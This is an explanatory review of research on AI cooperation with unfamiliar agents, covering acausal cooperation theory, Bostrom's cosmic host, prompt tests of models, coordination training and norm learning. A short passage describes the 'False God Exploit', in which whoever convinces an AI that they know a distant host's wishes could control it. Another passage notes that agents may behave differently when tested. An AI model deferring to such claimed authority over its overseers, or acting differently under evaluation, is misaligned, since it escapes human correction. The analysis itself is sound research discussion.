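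Treutlein calls a compromise coalitionally stable if no subgroup can make all its members better off by leaving it, and he shows that the Nash bargaining solution sometimes fails this test. In his model, a stable compromise always exists if those who leave expect the worst response that the remaining agents could reasonably choose for themselves. If they expect everyone else to go back to pursuing their own values, there may be no stable compromise. Two agents who cooperate can also leave a third worse off than if nobody had cooperated.

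This is a serious problem for ECL because its agents can't announce which subgroup they are joining. Each would have to work out which subgroup similar agents elsewhere are forming, and they would all have to reach the same answer. Agreement seems less likely when there are more attractive subgroups to choose from.

### Do distant agents with other values decide as we do?

The strength of the link between agents with different values matters more than anything else in these calculations, and nobody knows how to measure it. Finnveden, in *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, tried to estimate how much ECL should change people's priorities. Suppose people can benefit either their own values or those of a random distant civilisation. Let f be the average overlap between human values and those of distant civilisations, where 0 means people don't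 care at all about benefits to the other's values and 1 means they care as much as about their own. Let r be the strength of the link to civilisations that don't share human values, divided by the strength of the link to those that do. ECL then multiplies the importance of benefiting a random civilisation by

1 + r × (1 − f)/f.

Finnveden gives himself a one-third chance of ending up with fairly simple values, which a third of evolved civilisations with universe-wide concerns would share. Otherwise he expects to value benefits to such civilisations at 10% of benefits to his own. This makes f about 18%. He guesses that r is one third, though he feels "pretty clueless" about it. The multiplier is then about 2.5, and he suspects that after more thought he would put it between 1.5 and 10. If people already cared a lot about what aliens want, ECL would add little, because f would be close to 1.

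As in the example with a million music-lovers, the formula depends only on the relative strength of the links. If every link were a thousand times weaker, r would be the same. If the connection between people's choices and those of alien minds isn't exactly zero, this is a good reply to the objection that it is negligible.

The reply doesn't help if the links fall mainly between agents that want the same things. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, argues that this is plausible, at least for humans and early AI systems, and probably for advanced superintelligences too. The links could fall this way because an agent deciding whether to help others thinks about what its own values stand to gain, and agents with the same values share that part of their reasoning as well as their general approach to decisions. If r is one hundredth instead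 of one third, Finnveden's multiplier falls from 2.5 to about 1.05, and ECL gives people almost no reason to change what they do.

It is also hard to say what the link is. A wants to know what a similar agent will do if A helps. But that agent is trying to work out the same thing about A, so neither can settle its beliefs about the other before choosing. Treutlein compares this with acausal trade, in which agents that can't interact reach a deal by simulating each other, and he sees no sharp line between the two. Max Daniel, who commented on a draft of Treutlein's work, thought that writing on ECL had neglected this difficulty. It was one of his reasons for doubting that ECL has practical implications for humans.

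DiGiovanni's objection seems the strongest of these, because it would leave ECL with little to recommend even if evidential decision theory is correct and the universe is full of civilisations. Finnveden's estimate doesn't answer it, since r is the number he was least able to defend.

### Unknown values and infinite sums

Even a willing cooperator may not know what distant agents want. Oesterheld argues that people can find at least weak evidence, for instance by considering which values evolution tends to produce. He also recommends actions that should suit many different values, such as promoting ordinary cooperation, moral pluralism and moral reflection. Finally, he wants people to ensure that their descendants, who will be smarter and better at working out how to benefit others, adopt superrational cooperation.

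The uncertainty is less of a problem because ECL doesn't require pairs of agents to help each other. Suppose A can help B with little sacrifice, and B can do the same for C, and C for A. If all three follow the rule of helping whichever cooperator they can help most, each gets help from an agent it did nothing for. A only needs to find a value that it can advance with little sacrifice and that other cooperators probably hold.

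One consequence is that campaigning for one's own values becomes less attractive. Treutlein explains that a person who campaigns this way gets evidence that similar people elsewhere are campaigning for theirs, and the efforts may cancel out. This reasoning depends on the disputed claim that one person's choices are evidence about the choices of people with different values.

An infinite universe creates a different problem. If it already contains an infinite amount of music, A can't increase the total by producing more, and neither can a billion civilisations acting together. Defenders of ECL point out that the same problem would undermine ordinary altruism for anyone who judges an act by the total good in the universe. Treutlein assumes a finite number of agents and thinks a solution to the general problem would plausibly leave his conclusions intact. He is more worried that there may be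 a continuous range of agents and values, which his finite list of types might not capture. Finnveden likewise thinks his calculation would still hold given a suitable way to measure infinite populations.

The comparison with ordinary altruism is only partly convincing. An ordinary altruist can look at the difference an act causes, which is finite. ECL requires comparing how many distant agents of each kind will change their behaviour, and if there are infinitely many of both kinds, the proportions can depend on the order in which one counts them. So ECL needs a solution to the infinite case more than ordinary altruism does.

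The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research organisation that hosts Oesterheld's paper on its website, does not currently prioritise research on ECL, according to its *Overview* of the literature. CLR gives no reason, so this is weak evidence about the argument.

### Distant AI systems as partners

Many distant civilisations may have handed control to AI systems, or lost it to them. Oesterheld says in *Values and non-causal reasoning of superintelligent AIs* that people should try to cooperate with these systems too. Reasoning from similarity may come naturally to AI, because its source code can be read and copied. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, might also work out in detail what distant agents want, or simulate some of them. Treutlein thinks acausal trade of this sort is probably feasible only for superhuman AI, while people might manage ECL.

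But an AI that knows more about other agents could also lose its reason to cooperate. Oesterheld considers an AI that knows in detail how human-like beings behave. It might already know that, say, 60% of them cooperate, and would then learn nothing more about them from its own choice. It could benefit from their cooperation without cooperating itself. Oesterheld replies that a rational agent should commit to cooperating before it learns this, so that others in its position are likely to do the same. He expects AI systems to learn about superrationality before they know enough about evolved minds to estimate how many of them cooperate. This seems possible, but an AI trained on a vast amount of human writing might learn a lot about how people behave before it commits to anything.

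Finnveden asks whether human choices resemble those of misaligned AI systems, whose goals differ from what their makers intended. He finds the case for cooperating with these systems weaker than the case for cooperating with evolved civilisations that have not yet built advanced AI, though he thinks he might change his mind on reflection. Oesterheld also finds the case weaker, because engineers design AI minds while human minds evolved. Finnveden also doubts that misaligned AI systems control many more civilisations than evolved values do, so he estimates that including these systems would at most double the importance of benefiting distant civilisations in general.

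People also need some way to benefit these systems. In *Implications of ECL*, Finnveden suggests that it could be valuable to build AI that would still have some desirable inclinations if it turned out misaligned. For example, developers could try to avoid making it spiteful or unwilling to compromise, and try to keep it from making rash commitments early on. An AI like this would be better for other civilisations to deal with, even if it was misaligned. Finnveden doesn't think this significantly reduces the value of alignment work, and he calls the topic of cooperating with distant misaligned AI "very gnarly".

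### Bostrom's cosmic host

Bostrom suggests that a society of advanced agents may already exist, with rules that newcomers should follow. He defines the cosmic host as the entity or set of entities whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. It might consist of galactic civilisations, superintelligences, the operators of a simulation we live in, or divine beings. Bostrom thinks that a cosmic host probably exists, because there are several independent ways one could exist.

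The host may care about regions it can't reach. It could still influence them if agents there care about something the host controls and know that the host will act on its model of how they behave. Members of the host could coordinate in the same way. They might also converge on shared values as they mature. Either process could produce what Bostrom calls cosmic norms.

He gives both prudential and moral reasons for respecting these norms. The prudential reason is that how the host treats people, or things they care about, may depend on how people behave. He illustrates the moral case with everyday comparisons. A traveller who shares a sleeping compartment with people who want the window open should respect their wishes, even if strong enough to close it, and a guest should follow the rules of the house. He also argues that if there are moral truths to discover, a host that knows vastly more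 than people about everything else has probably made more progress on those too.

A superintelligence would be better than people at working out what the norms are and why one should follow them. If the reasons are prudential, Bostrom expects it to comply whatever its goals are. If they are moral, it may comply only if it has moral motives, which its designers can't take for granted.

Bostrom infers that developers should try to make any superintelligence a "good cosmic citizen" that cooperates widely, contributes to others' welfare and doesn't insist that human norms prevail whatever the consequences. It might keep some resources for its own purposes, but the wider order would determine how much. He also suggests giving it goals that a modest amount of resources can satisfy. Most people would prefer a guaranteed galaxy to a 1% chance of a hundred galaxies, and an AI with similar preferences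 would have less reason to fight its neighbours. Giving an AI such goals could be technically easier than aligning it fully with human wishes.

Bostrom adds that the host may want humanity to build superintelligence, because the host's norms could then have more effect here. On this view, the host would dislike delays that make it much more likely that nobody ever builds one. It might be content with a delay for safety work, provided that the resulting superintelligence was friendly to the host.

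These conclusions depend on many assumptions. Advanced civilisations must be rational in a recognisable sense, able to coordinate across enormous distances, and concerned about places they don't control. Their shared preferences must also give outsiders a reason to comply, and a superintelligence must be able to discover those preferences.

Each of these is open to doubt. Human-style reasoning may be an accident of one species' evolution. Messages between distant stars take so long that civilisations could hardly negotiate or enforce an agreement, and if they model each other instead, they need the same similarity between minds that ECL does. Some advanced civilisations might stay at home, hide, or not want to influence others. If one civilisation can impose its will without losing anything, obeying it may be prudent, but the moral comparison with a polite guest no longer applies. And reasoning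 alone may not establish whether a host exists.

Even if there is a cosmic host, it's unclear what its norms would require in practice. Bostrom's advice to be modest and cooperative sounds sensible, but people can find good reasons for it that don't depend on a host. The host makes a real difference only where its norms conflict with human interests, and a wrong guess about the norms would do the most harm in those cases.

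### Early tests on language models

*ECL-pilled models write constitutions for ASI* tests how current AI systems respond to such conflicts. It follows the same author's 2026 critique of Bostrom's assumptions and uses 30 scenarios drawn from science fiction, fantasy and indigenous myth. In each one, a model chose between an answer that favoured human welfare, one that favoured reducing suffering and one that favoured the cosmic host. The models answered first without special instructions and then after reading a "constitution" written for a superintelligence that was 90% confident in the host.

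The constitution came from a simulated debate among six delegates. ukc10014 lists them in *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, and they include a Kantian, a consequentialist and a representative of the cosmic host. The delegates proposed amendments to a document modelled on one Anthropic had published for its Claude models, and a language model combined the results.

Gemini 3 Pro chose the host's side in 18% of scenarios without the constitution and in 35% with it. Claude Opus 4.6 started at 7%, moved by only 3 percentage points, and mostly favoured human welfare. GPT-5.4 also changed little and mostly favoured reducing suffering. Most of these figures come from three runs per scenario, so small differences mean little.

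The author then wrote a second constitution that left out aliens, simulations and human welfare, and kept only the idea of choosing a policy as if for all similar agents. It moved Gemini 3 Pro 25 points towards the host, compared with 17 under the original constitution, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 26 points, compared with 12. These results suggest that the models were responding to the reasoning and not just to the mentions of aliens and simulations. But the second constitution also lacked the original's overriding rule against severe suffering, which may explain part of the difference. In one scenario, where siding with the host meant accepting the intense suffering of trillions of simulated beings, the original constitution turned several models against the host.

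On separate decision theory questions, the original constitution moved Gemini 3 Pro 29 points towards evidential answers. It moved Claude Opus 4.5 by 12 points, although that model's answers in the scenarios had shifted mainly towards reducing suffering and only 4 points towards the host. A model can apparently shift towards evidential reasoning without shifting much towards deference to distant civilisations.

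These models are now outdated, and the constitutions were only given in a prompt. Training a model on the same principles might have a much stronger effect. The tests also involved no real partners or consequences, so they can't show whether a model would give up anything for agents it could never meet.

In longer conversations, the models were better at criticising the cosmic host than at defending it. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.1 debated the idea, and the one told to be more sympathetic had largely given up its position after about two dozen turns. Gemini identified a practical danger in Bostrom's proposal and called it the "False God Exploit". If an AI is built to defer to a host that nobody can contact, anyone who convinces it that they know what the host wants may be able to control it.

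## Fourth view: train with varied partners until cooperation generalises

Under the fourth view, cooperating with strangers is a skill, and developers should train and test it as they do other skills. Researchers test an image classifier on photographs held back from its training, because it may have memorised the ones it learned from. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) applies the same standard to cooperation. It tests how well an agent finds mutual gains with many kinds of partner in many kinds of situation, including ones its developers had never seen.

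Most of this research is about zero-shot coordination, which means working successfully with a partner never seen in training, from the first interaction. The partners usually want the same outcome but can't agree on a plan beforehand, so their problem is equilibrium selection, which means settling on the same one of several workable plans. The two driving agents described earlier failed at this when they pulled over to opposite sides for an emergency vehicle.

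### Why agents trained with their own copies fail with others

Developers often train game-playing AI by self-play, in which an agent plays with copies of itself and adjusts to raise its score. This works very well in competitive games like Go, because each copy keeps finding weaknesses in the other, so both keep meeting new situations. But in a cooperative game, the copies stop exploring once they find something that works, because neither gains by trying anything else alone.

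*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) shows the result with a small game called Dual Destination. A red agent and a blue agent start on opposite sides of a grid, equally far from two green squares. They lose 1 point every step and earn 3 points for each step in which they stand on different green squares. One pair might learn that red goes up and blue goes down, while another pair learns the reverse. Each pair plays perfectly, but if red from the first pair plays with blue from the second, both go up and they earn nothing.

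With two equally likely conventions, half of such mixed pairs fail, and more fail as the number of conventions grows. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used a similar game in which four agents can divide four destinations among themselves in 24 ways. Self-play agents scored 990 with their own copies but 77 in cross-play, where each agent's partners come from separate training runs.

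### Varied partners, varied environments, or both

One remedy is to train with many partners. In a method called fictitious co-play, developers train several agents separately by self-play. They save copies of each agent from early, middle and late in its training, so the collection includes clumsy partners as well as expert ones. Then they freeze these partners and train a new agent to score as well as it can with all of them. In Dual Destination, the new agent can learn to watch which way its partner goes and take the other square.

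But the agent learns this for only one grid. Jha and colleagues found that it failed when they moved the squares or the starting positions, and preparing it for another task would mean training another set of partners.

Cross-environment cooperation takes the opposite approach. A single agent trains by self-play, with no other partners, but the layout changes in every episode. The researchers then paired agents from separate runs on the original Dual Destination grid, which they had kept out of training. The agents scored 0.931, where an ideal pair would score 0.955.

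The main tests used Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen and earn a joint reward for each soup they deliver. Jha and colleagues wrote a program that can generate about 10¹⁷ kitchens, and kept the five standard ones for testing. Agents trained in one kitchen scored zero in each of 100 new ones, even if they had trained with varied partners. Cross-environment agents coped with the new kitchens and did better in cross-play on the five standard ones.

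The paper argues that new kitchens prepare an agent for new partners because a habit like "move to the third square from the left" stops working when the kitchen changes, so agents can't build a convention on it. They have to learn habits that work more widely, such as cooking the onions, delivering the soup and keeping out of the other cook's way. In a study with 80 people, cross-environment agents bumped into their human partners least often and got the best ratings. They outscored fictitious co-play agents but not E3T agents, which had trained in the kitchens used for the study.

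The advantage of varied environments over varied partners is less clear than these results suggest. Kang and colleagues later ran both methods on four of the standard kitchens, and fictitious co-play averaged about 160 in cross-play, compared with about 132 for cross-environment training.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, combine the two. Jha and colleagues had tried this without much success, so Zhang's team looked for a technique that would help an agent learn from so much variety at once. Their method, Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP), has two training stages:

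1. Several partner agents train separately by self-play, each across many generated environments. The developers save early, middle and late versions of each and freeze them.
2. A new agent, the cooperator, trains with partners drawn from this collection, again across many environments.

During the second stage, the cooperator also learns to predict what will happen next. Its network condenses everything it has seen so far into a summary, z. From z and its own next action, a, it predicts the next state of the game, s′. Training maximises

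J − λL, where L is the average of −log p(s′ | z, a).

J is the expected score across all partners and environments, and λ sets how much prediction counts. L is small when the cooperator assigns a high probability to what happens. The cooperator already knows its own action, so to predict well it must anticipate its partner's. This pushes it to store information about the partner in z, which it can also use to choose its actions.

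Zhang and colleagues first tested CECP on a foraging task, in which two agents earn a reward only if both go to the same one of two goals and stay there. All the methods did well with familiar partners and goal positions. Self-play and fictitious co-play failed when the goals moved. Cross-environment training handled new positions but did worse with new partners, and when both were new it scored about half as much as CECP. So varied environments don't always prevent private conventions, possibly because a rule like "meet at the goal further left" works wherever the goals are, and moving them gives the agents no reason to drop it.

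In Overcooked, CECP had the best average cross-play score on the five standard kitchens, none of which it had trained in, and beat cross-environment training on 100 other new kitchens. The researchers then recruited 73 people, assigned each to one of two standard kitchens, and had them play one game with each of six kinds of agent in random order. CECP scored significantly higher than the other five. People also rated it the most adaptable and found it less frustrating and less likely to get in their way.

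Some of this success seems to come from judging how good a partner is. Zhang and colleagues could tell from z whether the partner was an early, middle or late version, and they could tell more accurately as a game went on. In one situation, a cooperator holding an onion could finish filling one pot or put the onion in a closer pot that would still need one more. It tended to use the closer pot when its partner was skilled and could be expected to bring the last onion, and to finish the first pot when its partner was weak.

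Removing the prediction term lowered CECP's cross-play scores. Partner variety doesn't explain all of the results, though. CoMeDi, a rival method that trains its partners to behave differently from one another, had a more varied set of partners by the paper's own measure but did worse with people than CECP. According to the paper, z captures a partner's general skill more than its specific intentions, and CECP is limited by the range of partners and environments it trains with.

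Kang and colleagues produce variety with less computation. They penalise partners for entering certain states of the game, such as standing on a particular square, so the partners have to find other ways to do the task. The main agent trains partly with these partners and partly with copies of itself, without knowing which states are penalised. On the four-agent task, its cross-play score was 957, compared with 77 for self-play and 236 for fictitious co-play. It also scored highest in all five standard kitchens in a study with 40 people. Unlike CECP, this method trains the agent on the tasks used to test it, and no one has compared the two methods directly.

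### Language models that coordinate without this training

Recent results raise the question of whether agents need special training with varied partners. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave language models a written description of a game and asked them to write a program that would play well with independently written partners. The models could run their program with a copy of itself, look at the results and revise it. They never saw any other partner, and each run started with no access to earlier ones.

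One test was Overcooked V2, a harder version of the cooking game. In some of its kitchens, the cooks have to establish a convention while they play. The table gives average scores over six kitchens. Mistakes can push a score below zero.

| Method | With its own copy or training partner | With a separate run of the same method |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 171 | −17 |
| Other-play | 142 | 15 |
| Fictitious co-play | 58 | 16 |
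| GPT-6 Astra | 179 | 170 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 185 | 176 |

(Other-play is a training method that discourages agents from relying on arbitrary differences, such as which of two identical levers to pull.)

The language models lost very little when they switched to an unfamiliar partner. Their knowledge of the game doesn't seem to explain this, since GPT-6 Astra could not correctly name any of the six kitchens. Two runs of the same model might coordinate because they share unspoken habits, but Chirra and colleagues found that programs written by different companies' models were compatible too. This fits Hammond and colleagues' expectation that failures between agents with the same goal will become rarer as AI improves.

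Training still helped in Hanabi, a card game in which players can't see their own cards and give each other limited hints about them. Human players often agree beforehand on what the hints will mean. When Chirra and colleagues gave the models such conventions in writing, the models' programs played better than earlier methods with a bot that follows those conventions. But the programs did worse than the best trained agents when paired with copies of themselves or with programs from other runs. An agent trained by self-play, with a model's program guiding it towards the human conventions, got the best results with bots that imitate human play.

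Language models do less well when they should recognise that no convention exists. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* with a game called Cat & Dog. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. Alice can switch on a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob can see the animal. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points, and a wrong one loses them 10. Either player can instead take a small guaranteed reward.

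If Alice and Bob could agree that a lit lamp means "cat", they would earn 10 every time. Without an agreement, Alice should pay to remove the wall, which guarantees 5. If she signals with the lamp instead and Bob reads it correctly with probability p, they earn 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10 on average. This beats 5 only when p is above 3/4, and p is about 1/2 for a stranger with no convention.

Gemini 3 Pro reasoned that a lit lamp naturally meant "cat", although it had noted that the choice was arbitrary, while GPT-5.2 reasoned that it naturally meant "dog". Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, usually made the safe choice. Newer models are not consistently better. Claude Opus 5 removed the wall more often when it reasoned for longer, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it much less often than GPT-5.2.

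Hayler and colleagues also gave all the models the same short text on general principles of coordination. The models then consistently took the guaranteed 5. Strangers may therefore need to share only broad principles, rather than train together or agree on a convention for each game. But somebody has to get every developer to adopt the same text.

### What an agent has to know about a population

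Even a very capable agent can't work out an arbitrary convention by reasoning alone. Bandyopadhyay, Çelikok and Loftin (2025), in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate in Populations of Socially Rational Agents*, ask under what conditions an agent could learn one from records of other people's interactions. In their main example, a hospital introduces an AI assistant that has studied how its surgeons work together. The assistant then works with a surgeon it has never met, who may prefer to work quickly or cautiously.

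In their model, two agents play the same game for a fixed number of rounds. Neither knows what the other wants. The AI's aim is for its partner to do about as well as it would with another member of the population. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues make two assumptions about this population:

- **Consistency.** Whatever its partner does, each member does about as well over the whole interaction as it could have done by always taking the same action, even choosing that action in hindsight.
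- **Compatibility.** Any two members usually do about as well together as in one of the game's best Nash equilibria, meaning one that no other equilibrium improves on for either player without hurting the other.

Consistency alone is not enough. Suppose some partners want the AI to choose action X and others want Y, and a partner's payoff depends only on what the AI does. The partner's own choices then need not show which action it wants. The AI can only guess, and it will be wrong half the time however many records it has studied.

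Compatibility alone fails because members may use something like a secret handshake. Suppose each member opens with five moves, choosing from ten options every time, and its partner must give the correct response to that sequence. There are 100,000 possible sequences, and records of 1,000 interactions contain the responses to at most 2,000 of them. If an AI gets a response wrong, its partner may refuse to cooperate for the rest of the interaction. The number of records needed grows exponentially with the length of the handshake, so plain imitation needs too much data.

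If the population is both consistent and compatible, the AI can learn to cooperate from far fewer records. It imitates a member only during an opening phase, then plays a fixed mix of actions for the remaining rounds. To choose the mix, it picks one of its partner's actions from the opening phase at random, weighted by how often the partner took it. It then plays its own actions in the same proportions as it did in the opening phase when the partner took that action.

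A partner that kept repeating the chosen action would earn, on average, what it earned in the opening phase. A consistent partner will do at least about as well. Because the members are compatible, the opening phase should have gone well if the AI's imitation was good enough.

Limiting imitation to a short opening phase can greatly reduce the data the AI needs. With N actions and an opening phase of t rounds, the bound on the data needed grows roughly with N²⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾. For two actions, this factor is 4,096 with five rounds of imitation and about 5 × 10³⁰ with fifty.

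The AI still needs some records. The paper proves that even if a population meets both conditions, no strategy can reliably cooperate with its members without further information about them. *Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents* (Çelikok, Bandyopadhyay and Loftin, 2025), by the same team, suggests as a practical lesson that imitating human conversations may be the wrong training goal for AI assistants. If an assistant behaves slightly differently from a human colleague, people may react in ways that never appear in the conversations it learned from, for example by no longer telling it what they need.

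The result is of limited use for one-off encounters. The AI has to interact with its new partner long enough to learn what the partner wants and for the partner to adapt, so the method can't help in a game with a single choice.

### The Concordia contest

Smith and colleagues describe a contest that tested agents in situations where their interests partly conflicted. It ran in 2024 as part of NeurIPS, a large AI conference, and 25 teams submitted a final agent. Every agent used the same small language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. The teams wrote the code around it, such as the parts that stored memories and made plans.

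The contest had five settings, all played in text with a language model describing what happened:

| Setting | What the agents had to do |
|---|---|
| Reality show | Talk, then choose, in a series of games including the prisoner's dilemma and stag hunt |
| Pub coordination | Agree on a pub with friends who prefer different ones, when some may be closed |
| Haggling | Negotiate prices with other merchants |
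| Labour action | Decide whether to strike, when a strike works only if enough workers join |
| State formation | Negotiate an alliance between two villages threatened by raiders |

Teams could practise on public scenarios, but the organisers scored the agents on scenarios they had held back, with different places, times, numbers of players and characters. In "resident" tests, most of the players ran a team's agent and a few were characters written by the organisers. This showed whether the agent's cooperation was stable and could withstand uncooperative newcomers. In "visitor" tests, the agent was in the minority and had to recognise how the others behaved and fit in with them.

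The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 (the worst possible result) to 1 (the best). Agents did worse in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Each of these requirements lowered the expected score by ten to twenty percentage points. The best agents differed from a simple "rational" agent, supplied for comparison, mainly in their skill at persuasion, while the lowest-scoring agents were poor at discouraging antisocial behaviour.

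The teams' work seems to have added only a little. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest* page, 15 of the 25 submissions beat the best of the organisers' agents. But Smith and colleagues found only five were clearly better than the rational agent once they allowed for chance. Several teams also reported that their agents had done much better on the practice scenarios, which suggests the teams had fitted their agents to those scenarios.

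These scores are out of date. Gemma 2 was a small model even in 2024, and it sometimes lost track of its goals or produced irrelevant text. Current models would probably do far better, but there doesn't seem to be a published rerun. The closest later event is the IAB Workshop's *The GLEE Competition* (2026), which ran in August and had AI agents and people play bargaining, negotiation and persuasion games for prizes. It ranked entrants by a competitive rating, so a high rank doesn't necessarily mean that an agent was good at finding outcomes that benefited both sides.

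### When a partner could gain by defecting

The strongest results for the fourth view come from games with a shared reward. In Overcooked, both cooks receive the same reward for every soup, so neither can gain at the other's expense. A good score there shows that an agent can adapt to a stranger's habits, but the game doesn't test what the agent would do if it could gain by letting the stranger down.

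Training with more partners doesn't solve this problem. Suppose developers train an agent on the helping game with a thousand partners, each of whom it meets once, and reward it for its own points. Since refusing always earns it 1 more point, it will learn to refuse, and the variety of partners will make it more likely to refuse strangers too.

The developers could instead reward the agent for both players' points. Helping then adds 2 points to its reward (3 for the partner minus 1 for the agent), whatever the partner does, so the agent learns to help everyone, including partners that never help. In both cases, the choice of reward matters much more than the choice of partners.

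The learning-theory result has a similar gap. Mutual refusal is the helping game's only Nash equilibrium, so a population whose members always refuse is both consistent and compatible by the definitions above. An AI that joined this population and always refused would count as a success.

Varied training is more useful when something else, such as a contract or mediator, already makes cooperation worthwhile. Agents still have to recognise a good proposal and expect others to accept it, and they could practise this with many partners. For example, the Concordia organisers designed most of their scenarios so that an agent could do well only by finding mutual gains, and included some uncooperative characters to see whether agents could protect themselves.

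### Measuring properties instead of running more dilemmas

Researchers often test whether language models are cooperative by having them play a prisoner's dilemma. The results are easy to score, but they are hard to interpret because the training data probably includes a great deal about this game, and a model may repeat that material without treating the choice as real. A model that is bad at pursuing its goals may also cooperate by mistake, in which case a more capable successor might not cooperate.

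Wording can matter as much as payoffs. When Hayler and colleagues changed "light on" and "light off" in Cat & Dog to "red light" and "blue light", GPT models chose to remove the wall more often, although the game was the same. Translating the game into German also changed how some models played. If such details affect the outcome, a model's behaviour in one version of a game is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

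The problem of agents behaving differently in tests seems especially serious for textbook dilemmas, which look nothing like AI agents' normal work. More realistic scenarios are harder to recognise as tests, but they also make it harder to tell whether an agent failed because it was uncooperative or because it reasoned badly.

An alternative is to measure the properties of an agent that affect how its encounters turn out, such as how much it cares about others' gains, how well it predicts what they will do, whether it keeps commitments that work against its interests, whether it notices and follows norms, and how easily others can exploit it. Researchers would need to find out how each property affects outcomes and, separately, how strongly a given agent has it. For example, experiments have found that language models sharing a resource manage it more sustainably when they consider what would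 happen if everyone acted as they did. Other researchers could then test whether a new model tends to reason this way.

Testing one property at a time in many different tasks is easier, and some of the tasks need not look like tests of cooperation. For instance, ordinary office work in which keeping a promise becomes inconvenient could test an agent's reliability. If the agent behaves the same way across many tasks, the result is less likely to depend on wording.

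This approach depends on having the right list of properties, and nobody knows yet which ones matter most. An agent may keep its word with people but not with other AI systems, so a single score could mislead. Researchers would still need simulated encounters to check whether agents with certain properties cooperate as predicted. Some properties are also useful for opposite purposes. Persuasion helped the best agents in the Concordia contest, but an agent good at persuading strangers to cooperate may be just as good at persuading them to accept a bad deal.

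## Fifth view: learn or work out the rules of the other society

The fifth view is that an agent should find out the rules of the society it is dealing with, because it can be good at cooperating in general and still not know what that society expects. Societies already have rules for dealing with strangers, about things like what to share, how to queue and what counts as a fair price. These rules help people cooperate with someone they will never see again, because each knows roughly what the other will do. A newcomer that discovers the rules and follows them can join in, even if it doesn't share its hosts' goals or reason as they do, and without them having to read its code.

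The economist and legal scholar Gillian Hadfield wants cooperative AI systems that can seek out and learn the relevant norms in any social environment, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*. She has worked on much of the research below.

### How far ideas of fairness differ

A newcomer can't rely on its own sense of what is fair. *In Search of Homo Economicus* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2001) reports on ultimatum games played in 15 small-scale societies. One player receives a sum worth one or two days' wages and offers part of it to another, who either accepts the split or refuses it, leaving both with nothing. Each pair played only once, and in most of the societies the players didn't know who their partners were. If both players cared only about money, and knew this about each other, the first would offer as little as possible and the second would accept.

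No society behaved like this, and the societies differed greatly. Average offers ranged from 26% of the money among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58% among the Lamelara, who hunt whales in Indonesia. In industrial societies the average is usually close to 44%.

| Society | Average offer | Share of offers refused |
|---|---|---|
| Machiguenga, Peru | 26% | 5% |
| Hadza, Tanzania | 27% to 40%, depending on the camp | 24% |
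| Tsimane, Bolivia | 37% | 0% |
| Gnau, Papua New Guinea | 38% | 40% |
| Au, Papua New Guinea | 43% | 27% |
| Ache, Paraguay | 51% | 0% |

The Au and Gnau refused offers of more than half about as often as they refused low ones. In their societies, accepting a large gift makes the receiver subordinate to the giver and creates a debt that the giver can call in at any time. An AI agent that offered them 60% to be safe might therefore alarm them.

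Henrich and colleagues think that players asked themselves what familiar situation the game resembled. The Orma of Kenya, for example, gave generously in a game of contributing to a common pool, which they named after the *harambee*, their village collections for schools and roads. Differences in how much people gain by working together and how much they trade in markets explained 68% of the variation in average offers between societies. A player's age, sex and relative wealth did not predict offers, so a newcomer may learn more from knowing which society it is in than from these facts about the person it is dealing with.

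Finding the right offer by observation is difficult, though. In *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective*, a fuller account of the experiments, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005) tried to estimate which offer would have earned the first player the most in each society. Their estimates were very imprecise because so few offers were refused. A newcomer that has watched only a handful of deals would have the same trouble.

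### Norms as shared classifications

*Building AI for the Democratic Matrix*, an essay by Hadfield, Rakshit Trivedi and Dylan Hadfield-Menell for the Knight First Amendment Institute, explains what such a newcomer has to learn. They describe a norm as a community's classification of behaviour as permitted or not, which people uphold by punishing violations. The punishment often comes from third parties, whom the violation didn't harm. It ranges from mockery or disapproval to expulsion from the group.

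The account starts with punishment because if people reliably punish the same things, even selfish agents will avoid doing them. Suppose that a bystander who sees A refuse to help B in the helping game will reduce A's payoff by 2 with probability s. By refusing, A saves 1 but loses 2s on average, so A should help when s is above 1/2. This works even if A and B never meet again, and it doesn't require A to be kind or even human. But A has to know that people punish refusing, and roughly how likely they are to do so.

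It is less clear why bystanders punish wrongdoers. They may have an innate taste for it, or their community may punish those who don't. Hadfield and the economist Barry Weingast have suggested that people also do it to show that they still support the existing order. Bystanders must also agree on what to punish. Small groups can settle this by talking and mocking, while larger ones usually need a recognised body such as a court or legislature.

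If the rules are unwritten, a newcomer has to ask about them or infer them from what people do, avoid and punish. Normative competence is the ability to make these inferences and act on them. The essay breaks it into detecting a sanction, working out which behaviour caused it, and adjusting one's own behaviour.

### What silly rules are for

Many norms would make no sense to an outsider. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) calls a rule "silly" if obeying it has no direct material effect on anyone else. A speed limit is an important rule by this definition, because obeying it makes other drivers safer. A dress code is a silly rule, although it may mean a great deal to those who follow it.

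The main example is arrow-making among the Awá of Brazil, whose men spend at least four hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers and keep the arrows warm in smoke. In one season they carried 402 arrows on nine trips and used nine of them. An AI system that learned to make arrows by watching them might drop the smoke and the dark feathers as useless. But the one man who made his arrows with bright feathers was an outcast whom the others mocked.

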